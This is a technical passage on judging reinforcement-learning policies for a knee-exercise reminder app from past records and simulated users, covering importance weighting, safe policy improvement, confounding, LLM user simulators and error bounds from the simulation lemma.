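Sequences are much harder to evaluate. The chance that the old policy sent five reminders in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so 1,000 five-step sequences contain about 0.01 full matches on average. About 99 data sets in 100 have no match and give an estimate of zero, while the other has a single matching sequence with a weight of 100,000. If that person exercised three times, the estimate is 300 sessions in five decisions. The estimates average out to the right answer, so the method is unbiased, but they vary too much to be useful. Getting 100 matches on average would take ten million sequences.

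A smaller policy change is easier to evaluate. If the new policy sends reminders 20% of the time, 1,000 five-step sequences are worth about 590 collected under the new policy itself. But over all 140 decisions of a stay, the same 1,000 records are worth less than one record collected under the new policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that importance sampling therefore restricts designers to policies very close to the old one.

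An unreliable estimate may look reliable. In a worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights grows from 2.8 at 4 steps to 256 at 16 and 5.8 billion at 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because episodes with enormous weights were too rare to appear. Capping large weights can also hide the problem. Analysts often check whether reweighted groups resemble each other, and *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) finds that capping makes this check too likely to pass when the weights vary a lot.

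Several refinements make better use of the data:

- *Per-decision weighting* counts only the actions up to each reward. In the example, about 100 sequences match for the first reward, ten for the second and one for the third, so the first two are usable.
- *Marginalised weighting* compares how often the two policies reach each state, and needs a match only on the current action. It works if the state records everything that matters about the past. If people tire of reminders, the state must include how many they have just had, and the old policy produced four in a row only once in 10,000 times. The missing coverage is still missing.
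- *Doubly robust* estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct its errors. It can be right if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are right.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) applies weighted, per-decision and doubly robust estimates to records from intensive care, where it is not feasible to try out a policy on patients. Agreement among such estimates is only partly reassuring. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats it as a diagnostic, because the methods share assumptions and can all be wrong together.

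A more modest use of past records is to screen candidate policies. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used one-step weights to choose which policies to test online. These weights avoid the explosion but ignore how a message changes later states, so a policy that slowly wears people out could still pass.

### Guarantees against doing worse

An estimate of 60% is not enough by itself to justify releasing a policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that returns a new policy only if the records show, with a chosen confidence, that it performs at least as well as a chosen baseline. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one candidate and the rest to calculate a lower bound on that candidate's value. If the bound falls below the baseline, it returns "No Solution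 Found" and the old policy stays in use.

For the knee app, the old policy achieves about 51%. With 800 of the 1,000 single decisions left for the test, the 95% lower bound for always reminding is about 46%, so the algorithm rejects a policy that is nine points better. The algorithm would need roughly 2,400 decisions to have an even chance of accepting it.

The separate test set matters because searching through many policies will turn up one that looks good by luck. Repeated testing brings the problem back. The original paper claimed that the risk of ever accepting a bad policy was at most twice the error rate of one test, however many rounds the algorithm ran. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit to the number of rounds times that rate. For a team that updates monthly at a 5% error rate, the guarantee allows a risk of up to 60%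 over a year, though the true risk may be far lower than the theorem can show.

The experiments allowed the algorithm an error rate of 5%. It accepted no bad policies in a small grid world or in a marketing task built from a large company's data, and its error rate was below 0.6% in a standard driving problem. The strictest bound needed 900 sequences to improve the driving policy, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. A looser bound based on resampling worked with as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate.

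Testing a whole policy at once can waste good evidence about part of it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed SPIBB, which treats each state-action pair separately. If a pair appears in the records fewer times than a set threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability in each state goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

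Suppose that on weekend evenings the old app did nothing 60% of the time, sent a text 30% of the time and arranged a phone call 10% of the time. The records contain 48, 25 and 7 cases of these, respectively. Because the phone call has fewer cases than the threshold of 10, SPIBB keeps its probability at 10%, however good or bad it looks, and gives the other 90% to the better of doing nothing and texting. A variant may reduce the phone call's probability but never increase it. It has no formal guarantee, though it did better in most of the experiments.

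Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each test and looked at the worst 1% of results as well as the average. In a grid of 25 squares, ordinary offline learning improved the average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large data sets, because the old policy had tried some actions only once or twice. The SPIBB variant outperformed the old policy even in its worst 1% of results. A rival method that planned for the worst case was too cautious. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and never went to the goal. When the old policy was bad, ordinary learning beat SPIBB on small data sets, since almost any change was an improvement.

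The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The knee app has eight states, two actions and a horizon of about ten decisions. To limit the loss to one session out of ten, the standard formula requires about 960,000 observations of every combination of state and action, or some 110,000 people staying for 70 days each. With a threshold of 10 observations, the formula limits the loss only to about 310 sessions, far more than the ten that could be lost. Practitioners choose small thresholds because they work in tests, so the case for using SPIBB on people rests on experiments with artificial tasks.

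Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) try to close this gap in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* by pooling the counts of combinations known to share the same probabilities and removing actions that the best policy would never take. On standard benchmarks, this cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude. A robot's wheels may well slip equally often in every corridor, but it is a guess that people respond to reminders equally on Tuesdays and Saturdays, and the guarantee no longer holds if that guess is wrong.

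SPIBB also assumes that the old policy is safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) drops that assumption by adding a *shield*, which uses the records to calculate a range for each transition probability. The shield blocks any action whose worst-case risk of leading to a state the designer has marked as unsafe exceeds a set limit. On four benchmarks it prevented unsafe policies in most cases, and it helped most when data were scarce. It would still need many records to handle rare harms. At 99.9% confidence, ten observations estimate a probability to within 62 percentage points, and getting within one point takes 38,000. If an exercise might injure one person in a hundred, it is more realistic to prohibit it outright.

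In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend improvement guarantees to neural networks that learn online. They do this by keeping each new policy near the current one, and they tested the method on 57 Atari games.

### What the records leave out

All these methods depend on what the old decision-maker knew. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the usual assumptions. The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, the recorded reward must be the one the action produces, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the action and the outcome.

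*Hidden confounding* occurs when the last assumption fails. Suppose physiotherapists choose who gets a reminder instead of assigning reminders at random. Half of their patients are struggling, which the therapists can see but don't write down. Struggling patients exercise 30% of the time without a reminder and 40% with one, while the others exercise 70% of the time without one and 80% with one. The therapists remind 80% of the struggling patients and 20% of the others. In the records, patients exercised on 48% of the occasions with a reminder and 62% of those without. Reminders appear to do harm, although they raise every patient's chance of exercising by ten percentage points.

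More records would not correct this, and reweighting can't either, because the correct weights depend on the unrecorded reason. The sure protection is to randomize the decisions, as in the first HeartSteps trial, and to store the probability used each time. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) describes work showing that standard formulas can understate the uncertainty if the old system was itself learning, even when the probabilities were stored.

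Populations also change. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the process that produced the data stays the same, and mention that advertisers often retrain their policies daily because that process changes. An app with records from volunteers in summer may have to serve hospital referrals in winter. Reweighting can correct for a different mix of ages if the old data include enough people of each age, but it can't correct for a kind of patient missing from the old data.

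Missing outcomes are easy to overlook because the remaining data look complete. For example, of 100 people who got reminders, 30 might delete the app and 49 of the other 70 exercise, a success rate of 70%. Of 100 who got none, 10 delete the app and 50 of the other 90 exercise, a rate of 56%. Reminders seem better, but if everyone who deleted the app also stopped exercising, the true rates are 49% and 50%. Counting every missing outcome first as a failure and then as a success gives the full range of possible rates, which is 49–79% with reminders and 50–60% without. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from these records which is better.

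### When records alone are enough

A team can work through these questions before it decides to skip new trials.

1. Did chance choose the past actions, with known probabilities? If people chose them, could someone who was there name a reason that the records omit?
2. How long do an action's effects last, and how many records match the new policy for that long? Fewer than about a hundred matches will rarely distinguish a ten-point improvement from luck.
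3. Do the records include the states that the new policy would create, such as a week of daily reminders?
4. Does the conclusion survive if every missing outcome counts against the new policy?
5. Are the people, the season and the app itself still the same?
6. Did the policy pass on records that played no part in choosing it, and how many other policies took the same test?
7. Is the lower bound on its value above the baseline, for small groups as well as on average?
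8. Could the policy cause a lasting injury too rare to show up in this many records?

If the first answer is bad, more records of the same kind won't help, and a simulator fitted to them will have the same bias. The team needs at least a few randomised decisions. If the second or third answer is bad, the team can choose a policy closer to the old one, which the records can support, or look elsewhere for evidence about the untried actions.

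## Building simulated people and testing them against real ones

A simulator can predict the effect of an action that does not appear in past records. The prediction depends on how the designer built the simulated people and how closely they match real ones.

### Five kinds of simulator

The simplest method is to write rules by hand. For the knee app, the rules might give a simulated person a 50% chance of exercising, or 60% after a reminder, and a 1% chance of deleting the app after two reminders in a row. In a *goal-based* model, people choose whatever serves them best, for example by weighing a healthier knee against the effort of exercising. The designer picks the considerations and estimates their weights from recorded choices. A *fitted* model, usually a neural network, is trained by behaviour cloning to imitate the person instead of the decision-maker, with no assumptions about the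 person's goals.

Conversations are too varied for most such models, so designers use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They can instruct it to play a user with a particular goal. They can also *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on real users' messages.

| Simulator | Data it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | None, only expert judgement | Leaves out whatever nobody thought of |
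| Goal-based model | A modest number of recorded choices | Treats habit, panic or confusion as a sensible choice |
| Fitted model | Records that cover the situations the new policy will create | Predicts badly or gets stuck in unfamiliar situations |
| Language model playing a user | None | Simulated users are too cooperative, too clear and too alike |
| Fine-tuned language model | Many thousands of real conversations of the same kind | Drifts when the task or the assistant differs from those in the records |

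Data that are easier to produce tend to be less realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text-based simulators of websites, software and people. One project it describes reused 384,000 existing human conversations. Another had a language model play the user, the assistant and their surroundings, and turned a handful of real examples into more than 90,000 artificial steps. The survey's map of the field includes many simulators of websites and games written as program code, but no simulators of people written that way, probably because human behaviour has no exact rules to copy.

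### Assuming goals or copying behaviour

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared goal-based and fitted models for human-robot interaction (HRI) on a driving task. A robot car in the middle of three lanes has trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes, and a human driver behind. The best move is to merge left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. A robot that doesn't predict this will lose time waiting for the human to pass.

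The "human" was a program, so the researchers knew exactly how it chose. The goal-based model assumed a driver who weighs five considerations, including progress and distance from other cars, and used the data only to estimate the weights. The fitted model was a neural network that predicted the driver's next moves from recent movements and the robot's plan. Both models started with records of the simulated human driving alone.

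The robot with the goal-based model merged in front even before it had any data on interaction, because its model predicted that a driver who wants to avoid a collision will brake. The robot with the fitted model never learned to do this from records of a robot cruising nearby at constant speed. Collecting new data with the robot's own policy and refitting didn't help either. The model predicted that drivers wouldn't brake, so the robot never tried to merge and the new records never showed anyone braking. The fitted model succeeded only after the researchers added data from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based one.

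A simulator fitted to records without reminders can make the knee app never send any, just as early bad luck did with the greedy app.

The goal-based model had an unfair advantage in this test because its assumptions about the driver were exactly right. The researchers therefore created eight altered drivers, including one with blind spots, one that stopped completely when another car came close behind, and one that tried to stay ahead of robot cars. The goal-based model still did better than the fitted model at first, and the fitted model caught up in most cases but never overtook it.

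Part of this success was luck, because two mistakes cancelled out. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would brake, and the robot planned only a few steps ahead. With a correct prediction, it would not have merged, even though merging was better in the long run. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up from behind to make the driver move over, and almost any prediction led to the right plan. A better prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, though Swamy and colleagues expect fitted models to perform better eventually if they get enough of the right data. Until then, a goal-based model is a reasonable start if the goal is obvious. We can fairly safely assume that drivers avoid collisions, but it is much less clear what a person is weighing up when they ignore a reminder.

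### Practising with a copy of human players

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents with a fitted human model and tested them with people. They used the simplified *Overcooked* game that Hong and colleagues later adopted, and collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They built one simulated player from half of the games to train an agent, and a second from the other half for testing. They compared the trained agent with agents that had practised only with copies of themselves or with a population of other artificial players.

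The rival agents scored very well when paired with agents of the same kind but badly with the simulated human. In one kitchen they had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited beside it while their partner filled the bottom one.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best rival in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers suspect this is because real players learn to work around an awkward partner, whereas the simulated player always behaves the same way.

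The simulated player had other faults. It sometimes kept walking into its partner, so the researchers made it move at random after three steps in the same place. In two kitchens it was a very poor model of people, and the agent trained with it did worse there. The researchers had also discarded games with very low scores before fitting the simulated player. That is harmless in a cooking game, but if a health app discarded data from its least successful users, its simulator would not represent the people most at risk.

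### Training against many plausible simulators

Often several simulators fit the evidence equally well. Designers can allow for this uncertainty by training one policy against all of them. Robotics engineers call this *domain randomisation*. For example, they vary the friction of a simulated floor so that the robot can cope with the real one. Carroll and colleagues suggest applying the method to people, and point out that the individual models need not be accurate if together they cover the range of human behaviour. A team can create the variants by refitting a model to different samples of people or, as the Oralytics team did, by varying an expert's guess.

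Suppose that in three simulators of the knee app, an isolated reminder raises the chance of exercising from 50% to 60%. The simulators differ in the effect of a reminder that directly follows another. In the first, it works just as well. In the second, it adds only 2 percentage points. In the third, it works but has a 1% chance of making the person delete the app, after which they exercise only 25% of the time. The table shows the expected number of sessions over 140 decisions.

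| Policy | Steady effect | Fading effect | Risk of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Mornings only | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Every occasion | 84 | 73 | 62 |

A policy trained only on the first simulator sends a reminder on every occasion. If the third simulator is correct, people complete eight fewer sessions under that policy than if the app had sent nothing. With equal weights on all three simulators, sending reminders only in the morning averages 77 sessions, compared with 73 for sending them on every occasion. If the first simulator is correct, the morning-only policy leads to seven fewer sessions than sending a reminder every time.

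The result depends heavily on the weights. If the team gives the first simulator a weight of 80% and the others 10% each, sending a reminder on every occasion has the higher average, 81 to 77. A team that doesn't trust its weights can choose the policy with the best worst case, which here is sending reminders only in the mornings.

No weighting of the simulators can account for a possibility the team never thought of. Without the third simulator, equal weights on the other two again favour a reminder on every occasion, 78 to 77. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from *Overcooked*. An agent had trained with varied partners, but apparently none of them disliked onions. When a human partner tried to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, producing worthless mixed soups.

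Deliberately varying the simulated people does help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed different conventions, then tested it and three other agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, it was the only agent to score higher on average than an expert human partner, though only narrowly. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) added conversations with varied simulated customers to the training of a customer-service agent. The agent's success rate with unfamiliar, difficult simulated customers rose from 21% to 25%.

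### Simulated customers are too easy

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much language models differ from people in the role of user. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail customer service while a language model simulates the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in the same 165 tasks as 31 simulators, with the same agent throughout.

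Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several measures, such as how often a message is polite, and each measure uses the formula

agreement = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) ÷ (simulated rate + human rate)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and the language model GPT-4o was polite in 49.0%, which gives an agreement of 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The last score compares the ratings that the two groups give the agent afterwards.

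The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, while real ones gave them in pieces, so an agent trained with simulated customers has little incentive to learn to ask questions. Simulated customers also complained less when the agent made a mistake. Because of these differences, the agent succeeded with up to 77.8% of simulated customers but 63.6% of real ones.

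Simulated feedback was also too positive. Another language model, GPT-5.1, gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for being human-like and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, though slightly lower ratings for task success. The test's own automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, did no better. People judged 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

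Telling the language model how real customers behave may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with one simulator on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like those of humans, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The index's behavioural scores compare averages, so a high index would not prove that a simulator is safe to train on. If half of real users exercise 20% of the time and the other half 80%, a simulator in which everyone exercises 50% of the time would get a perfect score on that measure. The study's real customers were also paid participants acting out a script, and they may have been more patient than people whose own flights were at stake.

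Newer language models have not removed the gap. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82–84% of users simulated by three leading models. Purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 points of the real-user figure. The size of the gap is uncertain because *MIMESIS* and the earlier study both give exactly 63.6% for real users but name different agents, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from the earlier study, part of their gap is due to a better agent.

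The researchers trained their own simulator on real conversations and users' reports of their thoughts, then trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Agents that practised with this simulator did better on nine unfamiliar simulators than agents that practised with GPT-5.5.

### Judging a simulator by the assistant it produces

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) asked whether training with a more realistic simulated user produces an assistant that real people prefer. They trained copies of one small chatbot by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user.

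All the main simulators started from the same language model. The most basic one wrote all of the user's messages from a summary of the user's goal. The second began with a real user's first message, and the third also gave the simulated user a trait such as impatience. The fourth also began with a real first message, but it was fine-tuned on about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation, and these scores were the reward.

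In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. They saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from it for at least five rounds. The assistant trained with the basic role-play simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is no detectable improvement (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-play simulator.

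The researchers also ran automated tests, some of which included an assistant trained on static records. This assistant learned to write single replies to real past conversations, without a simulated user. In the table, the first column of results gives the share of requirements the assistants met in 1,024 real conversations held out of training. The other columns give the judges' scores, out of 100, for conversations with different simulated users. The second fine-tuned user was built from later conversations with other chatbots and was not used in training.

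| Assistant trained with | Requirements met | Basic role-play user | Fine-tuned user | Second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play, real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-play, real first message and traits | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Static records | 61.0% | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
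| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant on every measure, including in conversations with simulated users the assistant had not encountered before. Fine-tuning explains only part of the 7.9-point lead over basic role-play on requirements met, since the real first message accounts for 3.0 points and the traits for 1.1. The people in the study compared only the assistants trained with these two simulators, so their judgments may partly reflect the better first messages.

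A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Two role-play simulators given traits and a real first message were based on newer models, one more than twice as large. They produced assistants that met 57.5% and 59.2% of requirements, which was not a significant gain. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a model, produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model plays the user more fluently without becoming more typical of real users, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates them better.

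Training on static records beat every role-play simulator on requirements met and almost equalled the fine-tuned simulator, which is a reason to hesitate before building one. That test suits static training, since both involve a single reply to a real conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained on static records. This fits the idea that a simulator helps an assistant learn moves that help later in a conversation, such as asking a question. Nobody has compared these two assistants in conversations with real people, so the simulator's advantage over good records is still unproven.

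The study has other limits. The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, or 1.5 billion in a repeat of the automated test, and stronger ones may benefit less. The reward came from language models, whose judgments may differ from those of users. The human test covered only writing in English. The simulator could also become less realistic as the assistant changed, because the new assistant's conversations would differ from those in the old records. Suh and colleagues propose starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new human data and retraining.

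Zhou and colleagues found that four specialised simulators, fine-tuned to act like users or people, scored only 47 to 67 on their index, below most of the ordinary language models they listed. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on the same collection of chats that Suh and colleagues used. The two results are compatible, because a simulator trained on casual chats may imitate them well but still do badly in a refund dispute. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script about a booking or an order, and Zhou and colleagues think these models follow such instructions poorly.

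### Testing a simulator in four steps

These studies suggest a sequence of tests, ordered so that real people come last.

**The team should test the simulator on people whose data it was not built from.** Before building the simulator, the team should set aside all the records of some people, as Suh and colleagues did, and later compare the simulator's predictions with those records. If the team holds back only some of each person's days, a model that has learned someone's habits from Monday's data may predict that person's Tuesday well but still fail on a new person. The team should also run the simulator for the full 70 days and compare the totals and departures with the real ones, since small errors can build up.

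Overall accuracy is a weak test of a simulator. Suppose the knee app sent reminders at random half the time, and people exercised 60% of the time with a reminder and 50% without. A simulator that always predicts 55% would miss the effect of reminders entirely, yet its average squared error would be only 1% larger than a perfect model's. The team should therefore check the predicted effect of each action separately. Realistic wording can also mislead. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely simulated messages matched real ones. Similar meaning, similar length and stopping at the right moment broadly tracked the quality of the resulting assistant, but word length and capitalisation did not. The team also can't use held-out records to test simulated responses to actions that the records don't contain.

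To test the simulator, the team runs several policies that people have already tried and checks whether they rank in the same order as they did with people. The simulator's training data should exclude the results of those comparisons. Three policies are too few, since a random ordering would be correct one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five policies.

The basic role-play user in Suh and colleagues' study would have failed this test. It scored the assistant trained with it 20 points above the untrained one, while people had no clear preference. It also scored all five trained assistants within 1.1 points of each other, although people could tell the best from the worst. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in mental health support, after repeatedly training a simulator against a second model used to distinguish the simulator's messages from real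 ones. The rates of different failures in simulation then correlated strongly with the real rates.

A simulator can pass this test and still overestimate every policy's success. It can also rank familiar policies correctly but be wrong about a new one that sends twice as many messages.

**Testing the new policy on an unfamiliar simulator can show whether it has learned to exploit a quirk of the one it trained on.** If it has, its advantage should shrink. Some simulators are easier than others, so the team should compare improvements over the baseline rather than raw scores. The assistant trained with basic role-play outscored the untrained one by 20.0 points with its own simulator but by only 11.9 with the second fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator outscored the untrained one by 21.6 points with its own simulator and 21.7 with the second.

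This test correctly separated the two assistants, but it still credited the weaker one with a 12-point improvement that people did not notice. Simulators can share a mistake if they are built from the same language model or the same kind of records, and a shared judge can favour the same faults in every conversation. The second simulator should therefore use different data and, if possible, a different method.

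**A small pilot with people tests the simulator.** Before it starts, the team writes down the simulator's predictions, including how many people will leave. Zhou and colleagues recommend a small set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, to check whether the ranking from simulation still holds. For the knee app, the pilot should assign reminders at random within the exploration budget. With 30 people for 70 days, the estimated effect of a reminder would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the decisions are independent. That is precise enough to show that a simulator is wrong if it predicts a ten-point benefit when reminders have none.

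A 70-day pilot with 30 people is far too small to rule out rare harm. If a policy drives away 5% of people, there is about a one in five chance that none of the 30 would leave. If it injures 1%, there is about a three in four chance that none would be injured. Harm that takes longer than 70 days to appear would also go undetected, and volunteers may be more patient than the people who come after them.

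## Deciding whether a simulator is good enough to start from

Suppose a simulator predicts that people will exercise after 61% of reminders, but a pilot finds that they do so after 60%. Even an error of one percentage point can build up over the policy's 140 decisions, because each response changes the situation for the next decision. The *simulation lemma* is the standard result on how such errors build up.

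### How small errors build up

The lemma measures error by *total variation*, the largest gap between the simulated and the real probability of any event. For a yes-or-no response, this is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes, here 0.01. Let e be the largest such error over all states and actions. Assume rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the simulator has the right reward for each state and action, so it can be wrong only about what happens next.

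Now apply one policy to a simulated person and a real one who start in the same state.

1. At the first decision the two are in the same state, so the expected reward is the same.
2. The first response can leave them in different states, but with a probability of at most e. The expected rewards at the second decision therefore differ by at most e.
3. Each further response adds at most another e, so at decision h the expected rewards differ by at most (h − 1) × e.
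4. Over H decisions, the total difference is at most e × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)), which equals e × H(H − 1)/2.

With e = 0.01, the lemma limits the error in a five-turn conversation to 0.1 out of a possible 5, which is useful to know. For 140 reminder decisions the limit is 97.3 out of a possible 140. If the simulator predicts 84 sessions, the lemma allows any real total from 0 to 140. (In the knee app the reward is itself part of the response, so even the first one can be off by e, and the limit rises to 98.7.)

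The limit grows with the square of the horizon, so a long horizon requires an extremely accurate simulator. To keep the error over 140 decisions below one session, e must be about 0.0001. Measuring one probability near 50% that precisely takes about 96 million observations, and even measuring it to within 0.01 takes 9,600 for every combination of state and action. Simulated conversation partners are much less accurate. Zhou and colleagues found a 34-point gap in politeness between GPT-4o and people, which suggests an e of at least a third. With an e of 0.34, the error over five turns could be as large as 3.4 out of 5.

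*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof overcounts because it adds e at every step, even though a simulated person who has already diverged from the real one can't diverge again. The chance that the two still match after t steps is at least (1 − e) to the power t. Using this barely changes the limit for five turns, which is 0.099, but lowers it from 97.3 to about 64.5 for 140 decisions.

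The limit can't be lowered without more assumptions, because Lobel and Parr's worst case reaches it. In the knee app, this would be a real person who exercises on every occasion and a simulated one who has a 1% chance at each step of giving up for good. The real total is 140 sessions, while the simulated total averages 75.5. If the same one-point error affected only the response at each step and not later steps, the totals would differby 1.4 sessions. The size of the error at each step therefore matters less than whether it affects later steps, so a team should check a simulator's predictions about people giving up for good much more strictly than its predictions about tonight's exercises.

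### Why a useless bound can go with a good policy

The lemma bounds the error in the simulator's estimate of a policy's value, but a team choosing between policies only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. Suppose reminders really raise the chance of exercising from 50% to 60%, with no later effects. A simulator that predicts 70% without a reminder and 80% with one overestimates each person's total by 28 sessions, but it correctly ranks sending a reminder every time as the best policy. A second simulator predicts 55% without a reminder and 54% with one. Its largest error is only 6 points, compared with 20 for the first, but it ranks sending no reminders as best, and each person would complete 14 fewer sessions under that policy.

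Accuracy does help the simulator rank actions correctly. If each prediction is off by less than half the real difference between two actions (less than five points for a ten-point difference), the simulator can't reverse their order. If larger errors do reverse it, the loss at that decision is at most the sum of the two errors, because the real difference can't be larger than that.

A similar argument applies to whole policies. If the simulator's estimate of every policy's value is off by at most B, the policy it ranks highest is at most 2B worse than the best one, because it may underestimate the best policy by B and overestimate its top-ranked policy by B. Over five turns with e = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 5. Over 140 decisions, it could be as much as 129 sessions even with Lobel and Parr's tighter limit, so the limit is again almost useless to the team. A team with a long horizon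 therefore needs direct evidence that the simulator ranks real policies correctly, because accuracy at single steps won't guarantee it.

### How much weight a simulated start deserves

A team can use the simulator's policy as a warm start and correct it with real responses, instead of releasing it unchanged. How fast they should correct it depends on how wrong the simulator may be. For a single action, we can calculate the right speed exactly.

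Let μ be the action's true mean outcome and μ + b the simulator's estimate, so b is the simulator's bias. The algorithm treats this estimate as if it were the average of m observations. It then collects n real observations with average x̄, each with a noise variance of s². The warm-started estimate is

(m(μ + b) + n x̄) ÷ (m + n)

Its bias is mb ÷ (m + n) and its variance is ns² ÷ (m + n)². The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

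warm start: (m²b² + ns²) ÷ (m + n)²

cold start: s² ÷ n

The warm start is better if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by n(m + n)² gives

nm²b² + n²s² < s²(m² + 2mn + n²)

The n²s² terms cancel, and dividing by nm² leaves

b² < s² × (1/n + 2/m)

With s = 1, b = 0.3 and m = 50, the condition becomes 0.09 < 1/n + 0.04, which holds for n below 20. The warm start therefore helps before the 20th observation, makes no difference at the 20th and hurts afterwards. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for this prior and a weaker one.

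| Real observations | Cold start | Prior worth 50 | Prior worth 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The weaker prior is better at every point, although it comes from the same biased simulator. The error is lowest when the prior's weight m equals s²/b², which is about 11 here and doesn't depend on n. Up to twice that weight, the warm start does no worse than a cold start, however long the study lasts, because 2s²/m alone is then at least b².

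For yes-or-no responses near 50%, s² is about 0.25. If the simulator is typically off by 10 percentage points, its prediction should count as 25 observations. It should count as 100 if the typical error is 5 points, and about 6 if it is 20 points. The number of simulated people doesn't affect this weight. A million simulated runs estimate the simulator's own average very precisely but don't bring that average closer to the real one, so an algorithm that counts each run as an observation will hardly ever learn from people. Zhu and Liao went to the cautious extreme and gave all their old decisions together the weight of one observation.

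Nobody knows b in advance, but the calculation also works with the average squared error over many actions, which a pilot can estimate. The calculation applies to the estimate for one action, but choosing an action depends on comparing estimates. An error that raises the predictions for two actions equally does not affect the choice between them, but a bias against the better action can do more harm than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the learner keeps trying that action and observing real results.

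### Transferring exploration instead of the policy

A policy from a simulator can prevent the observations that would correct the simulator. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a problem like a combination lock. There are, say, 20 steps, with two actions available at each. The simulator is right about everything except one state near the end, which can be reached only by taking the first action about 19 times in a row. Because of this error, the best policy in the simulator is to take the second action at every step, while in reality the first is best at every step. An algorithm that starts from the simulator's policy and sometimes acts at random will practically never reach that state. Even if it chose every action by tossing a coin, it would get there about once in 524,000 attempts.

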